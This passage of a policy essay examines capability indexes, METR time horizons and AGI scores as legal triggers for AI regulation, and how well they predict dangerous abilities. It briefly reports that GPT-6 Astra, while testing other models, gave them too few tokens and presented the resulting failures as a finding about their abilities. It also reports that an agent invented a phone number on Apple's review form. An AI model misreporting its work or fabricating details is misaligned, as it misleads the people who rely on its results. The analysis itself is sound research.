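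The paper puts GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4o should score σ(−0.69), or 33%, and GPT-5 σ(1.95), or 88%. With a difficulty of 3.5 and the same slope, they should score 0.6% and 7%. To estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, a computer starts with the observed scores and adjusts all three until the predicted scores fit as closely as possible. Two models that have no test in common can still be compared, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

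Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so more than four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. According to Epoch AI, the index now uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to get an index score.

The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score instead of results for single questions, because many developers do not publish the latter. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same. A regulator would therefore have to decide what counts as one benchmark.

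The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports, often with different test setups. A regulator could not easily fill the gaps from academic journals. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to compare the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The lag was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, so estimated dates may account for some of the overall lag. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

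### What a point on the index means

The equation depends on capability and difficulty only through the difference between them, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

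A law could not easily justify a cut-off of 160 on such a scale without saying what a model at 160 can do. Ho and colleagues tried to give the numbers a meaning by comparing them with METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85), and the formula is

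time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives a predicted time horizon of about 7 minutes for GPT-4o and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPQA alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median across 18 single benchmarks was 0.62, so combining benchmarks helps. But the exponential magnifies small errors. A difference of 0.2 units doubles the predicted time horizon, and the ten most capable models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of one another.

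Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model as new results arrive. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 164 points, while *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. New results for Fable or a new fit could explain the change. Under a legal cut-off of 165, Fable would have gone from exempt to covered even though the AI model itself had not changed. A rule could name a dated version of the index and freeze its difficulties and slopes, but that version would become obsolete along with its benchmarks. The rule would also have to specify whose version it used, since Anthropic runs its own, whose scores are not comparable with the public ones, according to the profile *Epoch AI*.

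Even without a natural unit, the index can be used to estimate how fast a compute threshold becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which measured only text prediction, implies a little under threefold. The sixfold estimate is based on three families of Llama models that give different results for how much extra compute helps, so the true figure could be anywhere from no improvement to fiftyfold. The estimate suggests that compute thresholds become outdated faster than the older figure implied, but it is too uncertain to use in a formula that adjusts them automatically.

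### Is there a general ability to measure?

Both methods assume that one number can stand for most of what a model can do. Early studies of language models gave this some support. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reported that three components explained 97% of the variance in benchmark results and rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) also found a few dominant factors, between one and three according to Hobbhahn and colleagues. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that such results may not be stable, because the models and benchmarks keep changing and are not independent of one another.

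A strong common factor also comes partly from testing very different models together. If children aged 5 to 15 were tested on vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, their results would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker among children of the same age. Similarly, a table covering everything from small models of 2023 to the latest large ones will show a strong common factor, because newer and bigger models are better at nearly everything. A trigger usually has to sort models near the frontier, which are much more alike in general ability, so their particular strengths matter more.

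The gaps between predicted and actual scores show such strengths. Ho and colleagues' equation predicts scores on most benchmarks well, with an average R² of 0.81 for those with more than 40 results. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variance. The first was close to the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

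Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and holds the record in mathematics, with 170, but trails Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. A cut-off of 165 would have covered only Astra on the general index and only Fable on the software index. Epoch AI acknowledges that the general index can underrate a highly specialized model. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out, and a model can have a cybersecurity score without a general one.

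Newer work supports both a broad common ability and many finer differences between models. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 900,000 results from 30 benchmarks in which models act through software tools. Its capability scores have a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's index, although the index gives more weight to mathematics and coding. *Messier* also cites evidence of the finer differences. Sha and Zhao found about five times as many separate dimensions in task-level results as in benchmark totals, and Yang and Wang found that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of the questions.

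The scoring rule inside a benchmark can matter as much as the choice of benchmarks. One legal benchmark in the collection has 1,000 tasks with about 60 checks each, and a task counts as solved only if every check passes. If a model has an independent 95% chance of passing each check, it solves about 5% of the tasks (0.95^60). At 99% per check, it solves about 55%. That improvement would greatly raise an index that uses the task score, but only slightly raise one that uses the share of checks passed. The right score depends on the use, since a lawyer may need every part of a contract to be correct, while an attacker may be willing to repair a partly working result by hand.

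### When the index and real work disagree

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI ran the test in November 2026 and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees, which none of the models met. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable.

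Their predecessors had also been level on these tasks in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which it treats as a failure because a manager would reject or revise every one of those pieces of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. The same kind of error put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the European table.

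The 17-point gap is only a rough measure of the index's error, because the October round had just 11 tasks, all from one organization, and a few tasks could move the average a great deal. Still, a near tie on dozens of benchmarks did not guarantee similar performance on work that is harder to grade. Hong and colleagues offer some reasons for this: benchmark designers prefer tasks with answers that a program can check, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests.

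*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate a model's capability. Any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, which inflates scores. But a capable model may fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, or because the tester set too small a budget. Combining many benchmarks does not remove errors that most of them share.

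### How quickly the tests run out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When the benchmark launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a figure Latent Space also reports.

The logistic equation shows why this happens so fast. A benchmark's score rises from 5% to 95% as capability increases by 5.9 divided by the slope. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models grew by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope of 5 would be useful for a little over two years, and one with a slope of 10 for about 13 months. They also found that progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, to 0.69 units a year, which shortens both periods by a fifth.

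Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). Some tests are also unreliable before they saturate. Mantell and Stewart report that, of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had recently reviewed, it verified one, called three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Errors in an answer key put a benchmark's real maximum below 100%, so a model that scores 93% may already have reached it.

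An index has the same problem. In the European example, a model that got every question right would score 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, the highest score possible. OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.11 in early 2025, with 97% on HumanEval and 95% on the mathematics problems. More than nine tenths of the points it could still gain were on the other two benchmarks, so above that level the index depended almost entirely on those two.

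Epoch AI's index has no fixed maximum, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which hardly any model has done well. Those benchmarks distinguish the strongest models from one another, so the scale is least certain in the range where a cut-off for frontier models would lie.

### What to do with a saturated battery

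The obvious remedy is to replace saturated benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its maximum, and they propose reviewing the benchmarks, the reference model and the cut-off every six months. With their method, each replacement produces a new equation and a new legal cut-off, and somebody has to run the new test on the older models or estimate the missing results. Epoch AI's method makes replacement easier because a few models with results on both the old and new tests are enough to connect them. Six months is still a long time if a benchmark lasts little more than a year, and writing and checking good questions is slow.

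*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examines whether the way a model solves easy questions reveals how well it would do on hard ones. It simulates saturation with past models, counting an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year all got it right. It treats as each new model's true ability an estimate made from the remaining items with item response theory. A language model judge is then given only correct solutions to the saturated items. The judge compares the new model's solutions in pairs with those of older models and estimates the new model's ability from these comparisons.

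Across 16 new models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, the judge's average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the baseline's. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the solutions or grading each one alone, did not reliably beat the baseline. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the judge's error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science, so a regulator would need access to reasoning that many developers keep private.

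The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better. The recent trend would have been a harder baseline to beat. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first wave of reasoning models in early 2025, which solved problems in a way the judges had not seen. In mathematics and science, comparing pairs did not beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. A trigger based on such an estimate would be most likely to miss a model that represents a real change in how AI works.

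Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks, which people supervise and then study in detail. In their first trial, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app. Most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

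Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials are hard to reproduce and cannot rank models cleanly, so the results can't be added to an index. The trials could instead support a rule in which a single documented success at a specified task triggers the duty. This would avoid averages and arbitrary units, and it could give warning before an ability is common. A failure would be much weaker evidence about what a model can do, and the regulator would have to decide how much human assistance a success may include.

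## Scales tied to something outside the test: task demands, human working time and human abilities

A regulator could explain a cut-off of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index only by naming the models on either side of it. Some researchers have therefore tied their scales to something outside the test, such as what a question requires, how long a person needs for a task, or how well people perform.

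### Rating what a question requires

Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) bases its levels on the questions themselves, as C-test ONE does with its difficulties in bits. For each ability, such as logical reasoning, researchers write a rubric that describes what questions at each level require. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate every question. A question at level 0 doesn't require the ability. A question that involves finding one entry in a long table and doubling it might be rated high for search and low for arithmetic.

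In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), Burden, Pacchiardi and two colleagues recommend a battery of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Human reviewers have checked the automatic ratings.

A model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right. Suppose a model answers 55% of the questions correctly at level 4 of logical reasoning and 30% at level 5. A straight line between these results crosses 50% at level 4.2, which is the model's logical reasoning ability. When testers calculate the success rate at a level, they leave out questions that demand a higher level of some other ability, because a model might otherwise fail a reasoning question because it couldn't understand the text.

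The rubrics also work for new questions, so a regulator can replace a saturated benchmark and keep the scale. The ratings also help predict results on unseen tasks. A separate program learns how the levels affect one model's success, then estimates the model's chance of success on each new question. Burden and colleagues report that these predictions routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. An AUROC of 0.85 means that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the program assigns the first a higher chance of success 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

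To give the levels a human meaning, Burden and colleagues propose that one person in 10^L should be able to solve a question at level L. One person in ten could then solve a level 1 question, and one in a thousand a level 3 question. A few dozen answers per question are enough to check the lowest levels, but checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 people. Researchers could instead extrapolate from easier questions, which is reliable only if the pattern continues, or recruit experts, which can show that somebody can solve a question but not how rare that ability is. The result also depends on who takes the test, since a physics question would look easy if the test-takers were science graduates.

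### How the averaging rule affects general-purpose status

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks. Burden and colleagues wrote a report for the Joint Research Centre to show how the Commission could measure this. They chose four domains from a list of 14 cognitive abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

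A regulator then has to combine the four scores. For scores a, b, c and d, the options include

arithmetic mean = (a + b + c + d) / 4

geometric mean = (a × b × c × d)^(1/4)

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Another option is to count the domains in which the model reaches a set level. Two invented models show how much the rule can matter when the cut-off is 4.0.

| Rule | Scores 5, 5, 5, 1 | Scores 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 |
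|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Geometric mean | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Domains at 4.0 or above | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The uneven model qualifies if the rule uses the arithmetic mean or requires only three passes. It fails if the rule uses either of the other two means or requires a pass in every domain. The even model fails under every rule, although it has no serious weakness.

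The 15 real models that Burden and colleagues analyzed are mostly even, so the three means are close together. These are seven of them:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
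| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |

For cut-offs from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, the choice of mean never changes whether a model qualifies. It matters only when the cut-off falls in the small gaps between a model's means. At 3.85, for example, GPT-4o qualifies on the arithmetic and geometric means but not on the harmonic mean.

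The level of the cut-off has a much larger effect. Eight of the 15 models qualify at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. If models must pass in every domain, the number that qualify falls quickly as the cut-off rises. Changing the required number of passes by one can also change whether several models qualify. Burden and colleagues suggest three passes out of four as one possibility, because even very good models have occasional blind spots.

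They leave the cut-off to the authorities but say that 4.0 fits what people intuitively regard as general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, but their table puts it at 3.90. A cut-off of 4.0 on any of the means would exclude GPT-4o and the largest Llama model but include a distilled model with 14 billion parameters. They also describe level 3 as "intermediate", although under the proposed human unit it would correspond to questions that only one person in a thousand can solve.

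The AI Act's Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scores far below any cut-off between 3 and 4, so a rule using such a cut-off would exempt some models that the recital covers. That may be sensible, but the Commission would have to justify departing from the recital. It could defend the rubrics, because anyone can read them and dispute a rating, but not yet the use of 4.0 as a human standard, because nobody has tested enough people to calibrate the scale.

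### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The tasks are mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the results. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), several software engineers attempted each task, usually making about four attempts in total, and METR took the geometric mean of the times from the successful attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so an expert supplied a time for each.

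The AI model then attempts each task several times. METR ignores how long the model takes and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side of the equation is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the same values give a horizon of about 26 minutes. A legal cut-off in hours would therefore have to specify a success rate.

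In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, the best models would reach a legal cut-off of 40 hours, or one working week, about two months after reaching 27 hours. They would reach a cut-off of one working month, about 170 hours, after nine to ten months. Lawmakers could explain either cut-off to the public, but neither would stay far above the abilities of the best models for long.

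METR also has to keep finding longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The set was nearly saturated again within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because there were few very long tasks and the times people need for them were more often guesses (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If a rule had set its cut-off at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered the model.

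### When a longer horizon means a smaller gain

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

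Their estimates predicted held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures. The largest corrections apply to systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some corrected values fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The estimates for the strongest systems hardly change. The critique therefore hardly affects a cut-off of several hours, but there may be another flat stretch among longer tasks. A model could then cross a cut-off of 100 hours after a small improvement, and nobody would know until METR had enough tasks of that length.

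Their analysis also shows that a 50% success rate is easy to misread. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, as the simple version assumes, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. A model with a 27-hour horizon may therefore complete some 27-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never. A regulator could not tell from the horizon alone which group a dangerous task belonged to.

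When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability without converting them into time, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's numbers therefore track ability on these tasks well, even where the label "minutes" is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work and that human time has the same meaning across tasks. They also report that human time predicts AI success poorly in some other fields. METR found a low correlation for video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found little predictive power across a broad range of paid work.

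A separate check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the trend more than the individual horizon estimates. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

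At the current pace, an error by a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress. A regulator could allow for it by setting the cut-off at less than half the horizon that causes concern. The interval for Opus 4.6 is harder to allow for, because its two ends are about 13 months of progress apart.

### Do benchmark hours carry over to real work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes a common reading of METR's time-horizon graph, that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. Naam reports that at an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

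Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's own measurements, and that conversion could account for part of the gap. Internal work may also include tasks that nobody could complete, which would shorten the companies' horizons. Naam discusses both objections, but a conversion error would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold difference. OpenAI has itself reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

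METR's November update partly addresses these criticisms by adding tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

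A regulator could defend a cut-off in hours if the rule described it as a measure of software work with checkable answers. A claim that a model can do a week of any kind of office work would be much harder to defend. The rule would need to name the task set and the success rate, and leave a wide margin for error. The regulator would also need its own testers, because METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, with its limited capacity, it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model.

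### Scoring AI against human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI in ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many tests vary together. Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and an AI with 100 points meets the definition.

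| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores are from 2025 and do not describe today's best models. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a difference that cannot be seen from the total.

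The score also depends on the choice to weight all ten domains equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 74, and a cut-off of 60 would cover a model that it exempts under equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, which is reasonable for a definition of generality but has no particular connection to risk.

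The averaging rule matters far more here than it did for the 15 models in the Joint Research Centre's report. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which makes its geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean also falls to zero as any one score approaches zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for a missing ability in another. Fourati instead averages over a range of means, from the harmonic to the arithmetic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. This measure seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "general". However, a safety rule based on it would exempt a model from duties because of one severe weakness, even if its other abilities were enough to do harm.

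Critics of the underlying theory say it relies too heavily on one statistical technique and may oversimplify human thought. Burden and colleagues, who also drew on the theory for their domains, note these criticisms and add that applying a theory of human cognition to machines requires care. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person. GPT-5's scores show that this inference can fail badly for AI. A model that gained 5 points by learning to understand speech could cross a legal cut-off without becoming any better at attacking a computer network.

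Google DeepMind has used human percentiles, which avoid some of these problems. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) calls an AI "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The company's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then showing where each system falls in the human range for every faculty.

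Percentiles are probably the easiest of these units to defend in public, because schools and employers already use them. A regulator could require extra testing of any model that outperforms 90% of qualified people at a named skill, and could repeat the comparison with a new sample if a developer disputed the result. The rule would have to define who counts as qualified, since in programming the 90th percentile of all adults is a much lower standard than the 90th percentile of programmers. It would also have to use skills at which people still outperform the best models. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, so percentiles for those skills are already close to saturation.

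## Whether general measures predict dangerous capability

A cut-off on training compute, a capability index or a time horizon protects people only if the models above it are more dangerous than the models below it. None of these measures tests dangerous abilities directly, so a lawmaker who uses one is assuming that dangerous abilities rise with general ones. The two do rise together across models of very different strength, but the link is probably looser among the strongest models, where most cut-offs lie. The link between what a model can do in a test and what people can do with its help is probably looser still.

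### Hazard knowledge and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared how 26 chat models ranked on general capability and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop weapons or attack computer systems. To measure general capability, they combined 12 benchmarks into one score per model with principal component analysis, the method that Hobbhahn and colleagues later proposed for the EU. For the 21 models whose training compute they could find or estimate, they also compared WMDP scores with compute.

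| Hazard knowledge | Rank correlation with general score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The original figures are negative because Ren and colleagues count less hazardous knowledge as a better result. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. In 2024, then, either a model's general score or its training compute was a good guide to how much hazardous knowledge it had.

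The figures probably overstate how well general measures predict dangerous capability near a cut-off. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to some of the largest downloadable models of early 2024, and such a wide range raises the correlation between tests, as it does for capability indexes. WMDP also resembles the general benchmarks in form, since several of the 12 are multiple-choice tests of knowledge or reasoning and one consists of medical exam questions. Carrying out an attack is a different kind of task from answering questions about one. The spread of reasoning training since early 2024 has probably weakened the link with compute.

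A general score also does little to predict whether a model's safeguards will hold. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had a weak negative correlation with general ability (between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of attack). The more capable models had more hazardous knowledge and were, if anything, slightly easier to trick into sharing it.

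### How many benchmark questions concern danger

General benchmarks contain very few questions about the dangers that concern regulators. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists as sources of systemic risk. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. More than 100,000 counted as tests of hallucination, mostly because a wrong answer to a factual question can look like a hallucination.

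The exact counts are less reliable than they look. Experts labeled 597 questions by hand to check the model's sorting, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs. But if only 31 questions in the whole collection concern cyberattacks, a sample of that size has about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them, so the check shows almost nothing about how well the model recognizes such questions. The total is also inflated. It includes 115,700 questions attributed to MMLU, the largest benchmark, which has only about 16,000. The rest appear to be practice questions from other datasets that MMLU's makers supplied for training. Without them the total would be about 95,000, and the share on cyberattacks would still be tiny.

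Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, although coding skill is useful to an attacker. They also left out specialized tests of dangerous abilities, many of which are confidential. Their count covers only the general benchmarks that developers publish, so it doesn't show that these dangers go untested.

Ren and colleagues' correlations show that a general test can predict an ability that none of its questions cover. But the prediction holds only while developers train models in ways that raise general and dangerous abilities together.

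### Epoch AI's cyber index and Mythos Preview

Newer evidence comes from tests in which models attack software and simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind the general index. The aim was to assess whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026, was as large an advance as the company claimed.

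On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Mythos Preview was also above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of the general index. This fits the view that general and dangerous abilities rise together, but it does not show how closely, and Epoch AI gives no correlation between its cyber and general indices. A regulator who had expected cyber ability to stay on trend would have been about 7 months behind.

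Many people at first thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. The gap between the models became clear only with newer, harder tests such as ExploitGym, in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its makers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score.

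The index mostly measures exploitation, meaning the use of a known flaw to make software do something its owner has not allowed. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and there is weaker evidence of a jump in it. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A rule about "cyber capability" would need to specify which skill it covers.

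### What a correlation of 0.9 misses

Suppose that general ability and dangerous ability both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across models, with a correlation of 0.9. This is an illustration, not an estimate for real models, though 0.9 is slightly higher than most of the correlations Ren and colleagues found. A regulator wants to catch the most dangerous tenth of models and sets the threshold at the top tenth on general ability.

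Among 200 models, 20 are in the most dangerous tenth. The threshold also covers 20 models, but only about 14 of them are in that tenth, so it misses about six dangerous models (31%) and needlessly covers about six others. If the correlation between the general measure and dangerous capability is lower, at 0.8, the threshold misses about 44% of the dangerous models.

Most of the dangerous models that the rule misses are just above the danger line. The rule catches about 99% of the most dangerous 1% of models, but only about 40% of those that barely make it into the most dangerous 10%. This is somewhat reassuring if harm grows steeply with ability. It is less reassuring if the regulator set the line where a model first becomes able to help cause a catastrophe, because a model just above that line is already too dangerous to miss.

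The regulator can catch more dangerous models by lowering the cut-off. To catch 95% of them, the rule has to cover about the top 24% on general ability, which is 48 of the 200 models, including 29 outside the most dangerous tenth. To catch 99%, it has to cover about the top 35%. Capturing that many models needlessly may be acceptable if the rule only requires testing, but hardly if it bans release.

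In the same illustration, the correlation is 0.9 across all models but only about 0.65 within the top tenth on general ability. A general measure is therefore much less useful for ranking the leading models by danger than for ranking all models.

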